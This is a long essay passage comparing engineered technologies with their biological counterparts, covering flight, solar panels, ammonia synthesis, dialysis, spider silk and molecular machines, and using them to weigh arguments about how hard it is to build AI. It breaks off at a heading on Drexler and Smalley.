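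Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, engines and balance, and told his audience that only balance still stood in the way. He thought birds could help with this. In May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that a buzzard recovers from a gust by twisting the rear edge of one wingtip up and the other down, so that the air rolls it level as if it were a windmill (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). The brothers built a glider whose wings the pilot could twist in the same way.

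The Wrights could not build their aeroplane by copying the buzzard alone. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright recall that they discarded the published tables of air pressure as too unreliable and made their own measurements, testing nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They also found that twisting the wings could turn the machine the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and fell behind. They fixed this with a movable vertical rudder, which no bird has. They designed their propeller, which birds also lack, by calculation. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had managed.

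Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Orville later could think of nothing original the brothers had learned from watching birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, because you notice how the trick works only once you know what to look for. The magazine also suggests that the brothers may have got the idea of twisting the wings from books about bird flight. Orville probably overstated the point, since Wilbur's letter from the time gives his own observations of buzzards. But an organism is easier to learn from when you already understand most of the problem.

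### Newcomb's objection

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same shape, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but its wings have only four times the area. Each square metre of wing therefore has to hold up twice as much weight, and each further doubling in size doubles that load again. Newcomb concluded that the first flying machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

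*The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary, confirms that Newcomb made the same argument in *The Independent* in October 1903. In the reprint, he grants that an inventor might build a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry a button across a room. Doubling its dimensions would make the machine eight times as heavy, but it could lift at most four times the old combined weight of machine and load, so it might carry two or three buttons. After enough doublings, it couldn't lift even itself. Newcomb thought the same law held for animals. The most common flyers are small insects, and the largest is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly has trouble taking off after a big meal.

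A flying machine also has to carry a pilot, whom Newcomb counted as 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of dead weight, whereas a bird's brain and nerves are part of its body. The bird therefore proves only that something the size of a bird can fly with a bird's load. Extending that proof to a machine carrying a man requires assuming that size makes no difference, and Newcomb used a law of geometry to argue that it does.

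Newcomb's use of the condor was weaker. He treated the weight of the largest living flyer as an upper limit on how heavy a flyer can be, when it is only a lower bound on that limit. The extinct flying reptile *Quetzalcoatlus* was much heavier, probably around 200 kilograms, though estimates vary widely. It was a better existence proof than any bird, but its fossils were not discovered until 1971, in Texas, after Newcomb wrote.

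### Speed, larger wings and lighter engines

Newcomb's law is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ ρ v² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed. If a machine of the same shape is *k* times as long, its weight grows by *k*³ and its wing area by *k*², so it can still fly if it goes √*k* times as fast. Doubling the size calls for 41 per cent more speed.

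A gull that weighs 1 kilogram might have 0.2 square metres of wing and fly at 12 metres per second. A gull seven times as long, with the same proportions, would weigh 343 kilograms, about the same as the Wrights' 1903 Flyer with its pilot. It would have 9.8 square metres of wing and would have to fly at about 32 metres per second, or 114 kilometres per hour, which would have been a frightening speed at which to learn to fly.

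The Wrights avoided it by changing the shape. Their Flyer had about 47 square metres of wing, nearly five times the giant gull's. By the same formula, it needed to fly at only about 14 metres per second. On its longest flight that day, it covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, so its airspeed was 13 metres per second.

Newcomb had thought such large wings impossible without a new metal. He asked for a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium is nearly light enough, but no sheet that thin is stiff. The Wrights didn't need the metal because their wings got their stiffness from the structure. They stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing above another with struts and wires, a method Chanute had taken from railway bridges.

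Larger flyers also need more power per kilogram. In steady flight, the power needed per kilogram is proportional to speed for a given shape, and the giant gull would need 2.6 times as much as the real one. The Wrights had met this problem as boys, when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. They later wrote that a machine of twice the size needs eight times the power. The true figure is about eleven (2 to the power 3.5), because the machine weighs eight times as much and the air also has to move faster.

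Engines had improved quickly enough to meet the demand. Introducing Wilbur's 1901 lecture, Chanute said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 steam engines were down to 10 pounds and petrol engines to between 12½ and 15. The Flyer's engine gave about 12 horsepower. At 60 pounds per horsepower it would have weighed about 720 pounds, almost as much as the whole machine with its pilot.

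Newcomb knew most of this. He wrote that a flat surface at even a slight angle will carry any weight if it moves fast enough. He also mentioned Alexander Graham Bell's reply that nobody had to enlarge a machine without changing its design, and he agreed that his law covered only machines "on the same model throughout". But he doubted that the alternatives would work in practice. He thought a fast machine could never slow down to land without plummeting. In September 1901, the month Newcomb's first article appeared, Wilbur Wright described landing a glider at more than 20 miles per hour while lying on his stomach, without injury.

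So Newcomb mistook a sound objection to one route for an objection to all of them. He concluded that the case against long-distance flight was about as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact can be. But in his 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people cross continents faster than birds. He expected this to take a great discovery, such as control over gravity. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he was still unconvinced that aeroplanes had made much real progress, although they were already flying. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages three years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's verdict.

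His mistake is easy to repeat with other machines. A scaling law can rule out a larger copy of an organism without ruling out every design that does the same job. The same law also shows why birds were weak evidence that wings could carry a man. By 1901 Lilienthal's glides were better evidence, because his wings had carried him.

### Which of them flies better

Aircraft far outperform birds on load and speed, according to figures in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, but the two are closer on energy use. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals and nine machines to see how well engineers do against evolution on the same problem. *flights of wonder*, a note on finishing the project, summarizes the result as "Evolution mostly won."

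| Measure | Animal | Machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest load | Strongest birds | Large aircraft | Machine, about 10,000 times |
| Top speed | Fastest birds | Fastest aircraft | Machine, more than 10 times |
| Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Wandering albatross, 1.4–3.0 | Boeing 747-400, 0.39–0.83 | Animal, 2 to 8 times |
| Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) | Monarch butterfly, 100,000–600,000 | Model aeroplane, 32 | Animal, 3,000 to 20,000 times |
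| Self-repair | Heals and regrows feathers | Needs mechanics | Animal |
| Making another one | Lays eggs | Needs factories | Animal |

The butterfly's enormous lead is mostly due to its small size. A monarch weighs about half a gram, so it goes further on a kilojoule than a machine weighing kilograms or tonnes. Multiplying distance per kilojoule by mass makes the comparison fairer, and the 747 then beats the butterfly.

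The albatross is still more energy-efficient than the 747, but it gets some of its energy from the wind by swooping between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) leaves that energy out of its calculation, which divides the bird's average ground speed of 12 metres per second by the roughly 50 watts its body burns in flight.

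We can estimate how much the wind contributes. In level flight, the forward push that a flyer needs is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, so

mass × distance per joule = (lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency) / g,

where efficiency is the share of food or fuel energy that ends up as forward push and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Size drops out of the formula, which is why it makes sense to compare a seabird with an airliner. For a 747, a ratio of about 17 and an efficiency of about 35 per cent give 0.61, the same as AI Impacts' middle figure. An albatross has a ratio of about 20, and muscle turns perhaps a quarter of its fuel into work, which gives 0.51. In still air, then, the two are about equal, and the wind supplies most of the albatross's advantage. Orville Wright reached a similar view of soaring birds. In a letter that Shapell and Willen (2012) present in *The Wright Brothers*,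 he judged that a buzzard glides at no better an angle than an aeroplane.

Not all biologists regard animal flight as efficient. In Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, the researcher Usherwood, who has studied dragonflies and pigeons, says that flapping wastes energy and warns engineers to be careful about copying it.

These figures favour the airliner in one way, because they count its own weight as cargo, although only about a sixth of a fully loaded 747 is payload. AI Impacts calls its comparison weak evidence about what either animals or machines could achieve, since the sample is small and neither group was optimised purely for efficiency. An albatross, for example, also has to find fish and raise chicks. AI Impacts has since added a solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, to its list. If the comparison doesn't count the energy an albatross takes from the wind, it presumably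 shouldn't count the energy the drone takes from sunlight either.

The differences in repair and manufacture are hard to express as ratios. A pair of pigeons can turn seeds and water into another flying pigeon in about seven weeks, while a 747 has some six million parts and needs an industrial economy to make them, as well as refined fuel and a long runway. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* uses such comparisons to parody arguments about what AI can't do. Its complaints include that aeroplanes flap far too slowly, need regular refuelling and can't hold steady in a gale as a hummingbird can. Each complaint is partly true, but none of them matters to passengers.

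### What Kokotajlo draws from the case

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to attack a common argument that AI able to transform the world must be far off because the brain is so complicated, efficient and poorly understood. He replied that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and puzzling organs even when a simple, inefficient design would work.

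An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Kokotajlo argues that the human brain would look just as it does now even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal, so evolution favoured making a small brain more capable. Refinements also required little extra search, because evolution was testing millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. If we'd see the same brain whether AI is easy or hard, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence either way.

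Anyone who thinks that some property of the brain will delay AI therefore has to show both that AI needs that property and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough of the basic ingredients. In flight, the basic ingredient was engine power for a given weight. Aeroplanes didn't need a bird's energy efficiency, and the control they did need turned out not to be very hard to achieve. Kokotajlo accepts that an argument could meet both conditions, and sketches one about how much data AI needs to learn.

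Kokotajlo's graph plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines against the year, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. Engines reached that ratio around the time of the first flight. He had guessed this before he had the data, though he checked the Wrights' engine halfway through his first draft. He acknowledges that the bird figure comes from a single species, that his assistant could find no figures for many early engines, and that many of the steam points use the weight of a whole locomotive.

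The graph can't show that bird muscle was the right benchmark. By Chanute's figures, steam engines became six times lighter per horsepower in fifteen years. At that rate, a threshold twice as high would have been reached only about six years later, and would have fit almost as well on a graph covering many decades. No law of physics makes parity with birds the point at which machines take off, because the power needed depends on size, wing area and speed. The match is therefore less impressive support for Kokotajlo than it looks, but when the key ingredient is improving that fast, even a rough benchmark predicts the date fairly well.

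Kokotajlo argues that the Wrights' insight and patient experiment explain why they flew before others who also had engines, but not why flight came in that decade. The record mostly supports him. Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound steam machine lifted itself in 1894, but according to Wilbur Wright it failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Solving those problems took another nine years. Someone who predicted in 1894 that flight was a few years away because the engines were ready would have been early, but not by much.

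Kokotajlo also argues that surplus power makes the remaining problems easier. He suggests that with engines a hundred times better, people could have flown a very crude design, such as a craft hung low beneath several rotors so that its weight would keep it steady. This was a mistake, as he later acknowledged, because a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise that kind of craft. The Wrights had reported that earlier machines with the weight far below the wings swung like pendulums. His general point still holds, since more power allows more designs, but people would have needed a way to control the craft however powerful its engines were.

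The hardest objection to answer is that flight may not be typical of inventions that had a natural model. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that it is fairly easy for evolution to find, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Readers of the essay also brought up nuclear fusion, which we know is possible because it powers the Sun. After seventy years of trying, there is still no commercial fusion power station. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for early AI and asks for a survey of other such inventions. Even without the survey, his argument achieves its main purpose, which is to remove a bad reason for thinking AI is difficult, but it leaves open how difficult AI is.

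### How long each claim took

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible at a bird's size, but they left open whether a machine could carry a person. The first good evidence that one could came from gliders, Cayley's in 1853 and Lilienthal's in the 1890s.

The claim that people could build an aeroplane took 104 years to prove, counting from Cayley's 1799 design to the Flyer, or less than five counting from when the Wrights read a book on ornithology. People remember the shorter figure, but when the brothers started, engines were already nearly light enough and others had made many of the mistakes.

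The superiority claim came true at a different time for each measure. The Flyer surpassed birds on load immediately, because no living bird could have carried its pilot. It was slower than a pigeon, but racing aeroplanes passed 200 kilometres per hour in 1913 and overtook the diving peregrine falcon in the 1920s. On energy per kilogram moved, AI Impacts' figures for the P-51 Mustang, a 1940s fighter, come close to the estimate for an albatross in still air, but the albatross is still ahead when there is wind. After more than 120 years, aeroplanes still cannot heal a broken wing or reproduce, as birds can.

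## Solar panels, fertiliser, artificial organs and spider silk

Flight is only one case, and may be an unusually easy one. In the late 2010s the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared a wider range of inventions with the organs and organisms that do the same jobs. He informally estimated that an invention typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gap to be larger and less consistent.

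### Christiano's comparison

Christiano compared machines and organs by estimating the energy needed to make each. For an organ, he counted the food energy in its fat and protein, about 1.5 kilocalories per gram of liver, plus a little for assembling them. For a machine, he usually converted the price to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A $1,000 machine therefore counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours, even if most of the money went on wages and patents. He warned that this could exaggerate evolution's lead by up to a factor of about ten.

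| Invention | Measure | Compared with biology, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Conversion efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Payback time | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback time | 2 worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Computation per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
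| Light detector | Overall performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

The table is rough, and some entries don't match the calculations behind them. For energy storage, Christiano estimates that a plant turning electricity into liquefied gas takes 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, while a liver takes 12 hours. That is a gap of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the table lists two. He supports the locomotion score with notes on drones and robot arms but no calculation. The results range from ten times better than biology to 10,000 times worse, so "typically 100 to 1,000 times" describes the middle of a wide spread.

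The sample is also unrepresentative, as Christiano acknowledges. He points out that there are many organs nobody has seriously tried to copy, because an implant that used a hundred times as much energy as the natural organ would be useless. Leaving those organs out probably makes engineers look better than they are.

Running is a useful addition to Kokotajlo's list because it went differently from flight, where, in his account, engine power determined when it was achieved. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that robot motors already beat muscle on both power for their weight and peak turning force, yet four-legged robots still run much more slowly than mammals. Small errors in timing a footfall build up and make the robot unstable.

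The numbers were rough, but other people used them. According to the wiki page *Paul Christiano*, Ajeya Cotra drew on the comparison in her forecast of AI progress when she assumed that a human-level AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain.

A more careful survey would help, and AI Impacts planned one. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists 32 candidate problems, from hovering to liver function. For each, the researchers meant to find out how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it and then doubling it, how efficient the first machine to match it was, and how closely that machine's design resembled nature's. This is close to the survey Kokotajlo asked for, but the project page still reports no results. AI Impacts has published only the flight study, and every page in the project's index on its wiki is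 about flight.

### Solar panels and leaves

Solar panels do better than biology on some measures and worse on others. Commercial silicon panels now turn just under 25 per cent of the sunlight that hits them into electricity (Philipps and Warmuth 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*), and some laboratory cells could reach up to 35 per cent. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of a year's sunlight as plant matter.

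Those percentages measure different products, since a plant stores energy as fuel while a panel only produces current. *Comparing photosynthetic and photovoltaic efficiencies and recognizing the potential for improvement* (2011) made the comparison fairer by using a hypothetical system in which the panels split water to make hydrogen. The panels were still more efficient over a full year, but photosynthesis came within a factor of two or three of them for short periods in ideal conditions.

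Plants probably do worse on this measure because their survival seldom depended on it. In full sun, a leaf may have to discard up to 80 per cent of the light energy it absorbs to avoid damage. Water, nutrients and carbon dioxide usually limit growth before light does.

Plants do better than solar panels, however, on payback time, which is how long something takes to collect as much energy as went into making it. Christiano assumed that a solar farm costs $1 per watt. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, $1 buys 20 kilowatt-hours. Each watt of capacity would take 20,000 hours at full power to produce that much energy, or 4,000 days with five hours of strong sun a day. He thought the fastest water plants could double in half a day, so by this estimate the solar farm takes 8,000 times as long, a difference of about four orders of magnitude.

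Solar power has become cheaper since then. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, put the average cost of a new solar farm at $667 per kilowatt, which shortens the payback to about 2,670 days. Most of that money goes on mounts, cables, labour, permits and other non-panel costs. The panels alone cost $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), and by Christiano's method they pay for themselves in 360 days.

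Adding up the energy directly is better. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, counted the energy used for rooftop systems in Europe, from raw materials to the finished installation, and found an energy payback time of 1.0 years for the most common type of silicon panel. The payback time is shorter in sunnier places. *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021) gives 0.44 years for an Indian roof and 1.42 for a Canadian one.

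The half-day figure for plants is reasonable for single-celled algae but too fast for duckweeds, small floating plants that are among the fastest-growing. *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species* gives 29.3 hours as the shortest doubling time in its group. Ordinary leaves are far slower. Lei, Yamashita and colleagues (2019), in *Why does Daphne pseudomezereum drop its leaves in the summer?*, estimated that a deciduous leaf takes 46 days on average to replace the sugar used to build it, and an evergreen leaf 219 days.

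| Basis for the panel's payback time | Days | Compared with a half-day doubling | Compared with a 46-day leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's price, $1 per watt | 4,000 | 8,000 times slower | 87 times slower |
| Whole solar farm, 2025 price | 2,670 | 5,300 times | 58 times |
| Panels alone, 2025 price | 360 | 720 times | 8 times |
| Measured energy, European roof | 365 | 730 times | 8 times |
| Measured energy, Indian roof | 161 | 320 times | 3.5 times |

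The measured gap is therefore closer to three orders of magnitude than four against fast-growing algae, and one or less against a deciduous leaf. A panel on an Indian roof recovers the energy used to make it sooner than the average evergreen leaf does. However, the leaf figures cover only the leaf itself, and a whole tree takes much longer than 46 days. *Applying the economic concept of profitability to leaves* notes that leaves presumably have to help supply the energy for stems and roots as well.

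The measured figures also favour panels by counting each unit of electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it, which contains several times as much energy. Data from Stucki and colleagues allow a stricter count that includes only the energy in the electricity itself. Over a 30-year life, the system uses 0.44 megajoules of fuel for each kilowatt-hour it delivers, or 13.2 megajoules for every kilowatt-hour of yearly output. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so the energy payback time is 3.7 years and the gap with algae is about 3.4 orders of magnitude. The shorter payback time is fairer if panels replace power stations, and the longer one is fairer if their electricity has to supply heat that fuel would otherwise provide.

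Christiano separately estimated that ten square metres of leaf take a million times less energy to make than ten square metres of panel. He distrusted this estimate because it implied that a plant needs only about a minute to recover the energy used to make its leaves. The error comes from the weight of the leaves. He used 40 grams for ten square metres, although his own figure of 20 to 50 grams per square metre gives 200 to 500. He also applied the calorie content of fresh spinach, which is mostly water, to what was a dry weight. Lei and colleagues estimate that building a gram of leaf takes about 1.5 grams of sugar, which comes to about 2.3 kilowatt-hours for 350 grams of leaf. With that figure, the plant needs about four hours of strong sun to recover the energy, which fits how fast plants grow, and the leaves take about 17,000 times less energy to make than the panel.

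Panels do better if we count the return over a whole lifetime. A panel that lasts 30 years returns the energy used to make it 30 times over, or eight times on the stricter count. By the figures that Lei and colleagues use, a gram of leaf takes 1.5 grams of sugar to build and returns about 4 grams beyond that, so the plant gets back less than four times what it put in. Someone buying a power station wants the lifetime return, but payback time matters more for something that has to grow by reinvesting its own output, such as an alga.

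### Ammonia with and without heat

Nitrogen gas makes up most of the air, but plants can't use it until something breaks the triple bond between its two atoms, one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Some bacteria break it at ordinary temperatures and pressures, turning the nitrogen into ammonia. Chemists have known since the 1880s that bacteria in the roots of peas and beans do this. The industrial process that makes nearly all the world's nitrogen fertiliser works differently.

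The industrial reaction combines one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen to make two of ammonia. Because the reaction gives off heat, low temperatures favour ammonia, but factory catalysts work far too slowly at those temperatures. Heating speeds them up but shifts the balance back towards the starting gases. At 500°C and normal pressure, only about 0.1 per cent of the mixture is ammonia at equilibrium. Raising the pressure increases the share of ammonia, because four gas molecules turn into two, which take up less room. At 200 atmospheres the share rises to about 18 per cent. The plant then cools the mixture, drains off the liquid ammonia and sends the remaining gas through the reactor again.

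Fritz Haber fixed nitrogen on a laboratory bench in 1909, and Carl Bosch scaled the process up for industry. Bosch's first reactors burst after about 80 hours because hot compressed hydrogen drew the carbon out of the steel and left it brittle. He lined them with soft iron and drilled small holes in the outer shell to let the leaking hydrogen escape. The first full-scale plant opened in 1913. *The global nitrogen cycle in the twenty-first century* (Fowler et al., 2013) estimated that factories fixed 120 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, while microbes fixed about 58 million in wild ecosystems on land, 60 million on farms and 140 million in the sea.

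The bacteria probably use more energy than a factory does, even though they have no furnace or compressor. Their enzyme, nitrogenase, uses eight electrons and 16 molecules of ATP to make two molecules of ammonia, and two of those electrons are wasted on making hydrogen. Supplying eight electrons as hydrogen gas would take four molecules, which is about 970 kilojoules per mole of nitrogen. The ATP adds about 800. The total is roughly 880 kilojoules per mole of ammonia, before counting what the cell loses in making its ATP from food. A good modern gas-fed plant uses about 28 gigajoules per tonne, or 480 kilojoules per mole. The comparison mixes two kinds of energy and is only approximate, but it puts the bacteria's energy use at nearly twice the factory's.

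So nitrogenase proves that ammonia can be made under mild conditions, and people often take it as proof that doing so would be cheap. Chemists have spent decades looking for catalysts that work under similar conditions. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock made ammonia at room temperature and pressure with a molybdenum compound, but each molybdenum atom produced only about eight molecules before the catalyst failed. By 2019 Yuya Ashida and colleagues had reached 4,350 molecules per atom, at about two a second, which is close to the enzyme's speed. In 2023 they reported 60,000, at up to 13 a second.

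In this narrow sense, chemists have made a catalyst that outperforms nitrogenase. But the catalyst gets its electrons from samarium diiodide, which supplies only one per molecule. Making a kilogram of ammonia takes about 71 kilograms of the compound, which takes energy to make or regenerate.

Electricity would be a more practical source of electrons. Early results were unreliable because the amounts of ammonia were often so small that contamination from the air or laboratory gloves could account for them. Andersen and colleagues (2019) tested several reported methods using a heavier isotope of nitrogen to distinguish newly made ammonia from contamination. They could confirm only one method, which deposits lithium metal that then reacts with nitrogen. In 2024 Li and colleagues ran a lithium cell at normal pressure for 300 hours, with about 64 per cent of the current going into ammonia.

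Depositing lithium takes about 3 volts. Even if no current were wasted, making a mole of ammonia would take about 880 kilojoules of electricity, not counting the hydrogen. An ordinary factory needs little more than half as much energy, including the hydrogen. The conditions are now as mild as the bacterium's, but the Haber-Bosch process still makes almost all industrial ammonia.

### The dialysis machine

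Willem Kolff built the first practical artificial kidney in the occupied Netherlands in 1943, using cellophane sausage casing as the filter. Modern machines, which keep millions of people alive, work on the same principle. Blood runs along one side of a thin membrane, and waste diffuses through it into clean fluid on the other.

Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine running at 2 to 3 kilowatts for ten hours a week averages 170 watts. He guessed that the kidneys use 0.5 watts, because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's weight and the body runs on about 80 watts. But kidneys use much more energy for their weight than most tissues, and their actual consumption is closer to 6 watts. With that correction, the machine uses less than 30 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than 340 times.

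However, the usual three dialysis sessions a week clear only about a tenth as much waste as healthy kidneys do. Adjusting for that brings the gap back to a factor of nearly 300, so Christiano's estimate of two to three orders of magnitude is about right, although he reached it through two errors that cancel. Kidneys also release a hormone that stimulates the body to make red blood cells, and dialysis patients often have to take this hormone as a drug.

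A dialysis machine works because it doesn't have to fit inside the body. It stands beside a bed, plugs into the mains and uses 120 litres or more of purified water per session. An implantable version would lose most of those advantages, and despite decades of work, no implantable artificial kidney is in routine use.

### Spider silk

Engineers have tried to reproduce spider silk itself. Spiders hang from a thread called dragline silk, which is about as strong as good steel and much lighter. Its most unusual property is toughness, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks. *The mechanical design of spider silks* (Gosline et al., 1999) lists dragline silk's toughness as 160 megajoules per cubic metre, over three times that of the synthetic fibre Kevlar.

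Spiders are hard to farm because they tend to eat one another. In 2009 Simon Peers and Nicholas Godley exhibited a golden cloth just over three metres long, which had taken about four years to make with silk from more than a million wild spiders in Madagascar. Companies have therefore tried to put the spider's genes into organisms that are easier to keep.

Nexia Biotechnologies, a Canadian firm, bred goats that produced spider silk proteins in their milk. In 2002 its researchers and US Army scientists reported spinning fibres from silk protein made in mammalian cells, but the fibres were much weaker than natural spider silk. Nexia never brought a silk fibre to market. Later firms mostly used microbes. Bolt Threads in California sold 50 neckties at $314 each in 2017, then turned to a leather substitute and cosmetic ingredients. AMSilk in Germany supplied the fibre for a prototype Adidas shoe.

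The Japanese firm Spiber showed a prototype parka in 2015 and then found that the original material shrank too much when wet. Dragline silk can shrink to about half its length, which may help keep a web taut in dew but would ruin a coat. The firm redesigned the protein, sold 50 parkas in 2019, and no longer describes its product as spider silk.

The two main difficulties in making artificial spider silk are producing the protein and spinning it into fibre. The natural proteins are very long and repetitive, and bacteria used to make them tend to cut out the repeats or run short of the few amino acids needed in bulk. Shorter proteins are easier to make but give weaker fibres. To spin silk, a spider stores the protein in water at a concentration that would make it clump in most laboratory flasks, then draws the liquid down a narrowing duct. In the duct, rising acidity and the pull on the thread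 line the molecules up and lock some of them into tiny crystals. Engineers have usually dissolved the protein in harsh solvents instead and stretched the fibre afterwards.

Laboratories have nevertheless come very close to matching spider silk. Bowen and colleagues (2018) joined protein pieces made in bacteria into a chain longer than the spider's own, then spun it into fibres that nearly matched dragline silk. Mi and colleagues (2023) put a spider gene into silkworms, which already spin silk, and reported a fibre stronger and tougher than typical dragline.

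| Fibre | Strength (gigapascals) | Toughness (megajoules per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Dragline silk | 1.1 | 160 |
| High-tensile steel | 1.5 | 6 |
| Kevlar | 3.6 | 50 |
| Bacterial protein, Bowen and colleagues | 1.0 | 114 |
| Altered silkworms, Mi and colleagues | 1.3 | 319 |

The silkworm route looks the easiest to scale up, since farmers already raise silkworms in enormous numbers. It also leaves spinning, the hardest step, to the silkworm. Chemists surpassed spider silk in strength alone in the 1960s with Kevlar. It contains no protein, and factories spin it from hot concentrated sulphuric acid.

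### Winning on different terms

Kevlar's acid bath, Bosch's pressure vessels and the furnaces that purify silicon for solar panels would all kill a living thing. An organism has to carry out its chemistry inside its own body with whatever it can find nearby, whereas engineers can use a steel vessel, bring in fuel and keep a safe distance. Most of the cases where engineering clearly beats biology depend on that freedom or on judging success by a different measure, such as tonnes of fertiliser a year.

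Engineers have done much less well when they work under the organism's conditions. After Haber first synthesised ammonia, chemists took over a century to find a catalyst that makes it at room temperature faster than nitrogenase does, and that catalyst still depends on an expensive supply of electrons. After more than twenty years of commercial effort, companies using bacteria with spider genes have yet to sell a cheap rival to dragline silk. Still, these cases show that evolution's designs are not out of reach. The engineers were also all human, and a much more capable designer might need less time.

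The strength of the buildability claim therefore depends heavily on the conditions chosen. The record is encouraging for the prediction that engineers will find some way to do what an organism does, using any equipment they like. It gives much less support to the prediction that they will build a microscopic machine that runs on air and sunlight without that equipment.

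## Cells and the case for molecular machines

Cells build things molecule by molecule, in water, without furnaces or pressure vessels. This fact is the starting point for proposals for molecular manufacturing, which would use factories with working parts only a few thousand atoms in size. The argument goes from cells to artificial machines made of protein, and from those to machines made of diamond and similar materials. Cells are strong evidence that protein machines are possible but weak evidence about diamond ones. The case for diamond rested on calculation for several decades, and experimenters have been able to test its central idea properly only since 2025.

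### From the ribosome to *Nanosystems*

A ribosome moves along a strand of RNA three letters at a time. Each set of three letters matches a carrier molecule with a particular amino acid attached, and the ribosome joins that amino acid to the growing protein. In 2004 Annett Sievers and colleagues found that the ribosome speeds up this reaction by a factor of about ten million. Nearly all of the speedup came from holding the two reacting ends in the right position and keeping water out. A ribosome therefore does chemistry largely by putting molecules in the right place, in an order set by the digital code in the RNA.

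In his 1981 paper, Drexler listed engineering parts beside their counterparts in cells, such as cables beside collagen fibres and production lines beside ribosomes. He proposed designing new proteins to do the same jobs and, eventually, to build other things by holding reactive molecules in place. He argued that engineers could design these proteins even though nobody could yet predict how natural proteins fold, because they could choose sequences that fold predictably.

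In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed and made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The claim that molecular machines can be built has therefore held up well for simple protein devices.

*Nanosystems* (1992) goes much further. Its machines have diamondoid gears, bearings and arms, work in a vacuum, and build by *mechanosynthesis*, which means mechanically positioning reactive molecules so that chosen bonds form at chosen places. A stiff arm would carry a reactive fragment to a spot on the workpiece, press until a bond formed, then pull away and leave the fragment behind. One design is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule.

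A ribosome does something similar, but it makes only one kind of bond, between about twenty closely related building blocks, and no known organism builds diamond.

### Why Drexler wanted stiff parts

At room temperature, heat keeps every molecule moving. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, its tip strays from its resting place by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B*T* / *k*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a square arm of width *w* and length *L*, fixed at one end, the stiffness against bending is *Ew*⁴/4*L*³. Here *E* is the material's resistance to stretching, about 3 gigapascals for a stiff protein and over 1,000 for diamond.

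The tip of a diamond arm 20 nanometres long and 4 wide strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a seventh of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The tip of a protein arm the same size strays by about 0.4 nanometres, nearly three times that distance, so the arm would often attach its fragment to the wrong atom.

Enzymes avoid this problem by gripping a molecule in a pocket that fits it closely, so the two move together. But each pocket suits only a few molecules, and a cell needs thousands of different enzymes. A stiff arm could aim one tool at any spot on a workpiece. This is a good reason to expect stiff machines to be more versatile than proteins, provided the tool can carry out the reaction.

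### Drexler and Smalley

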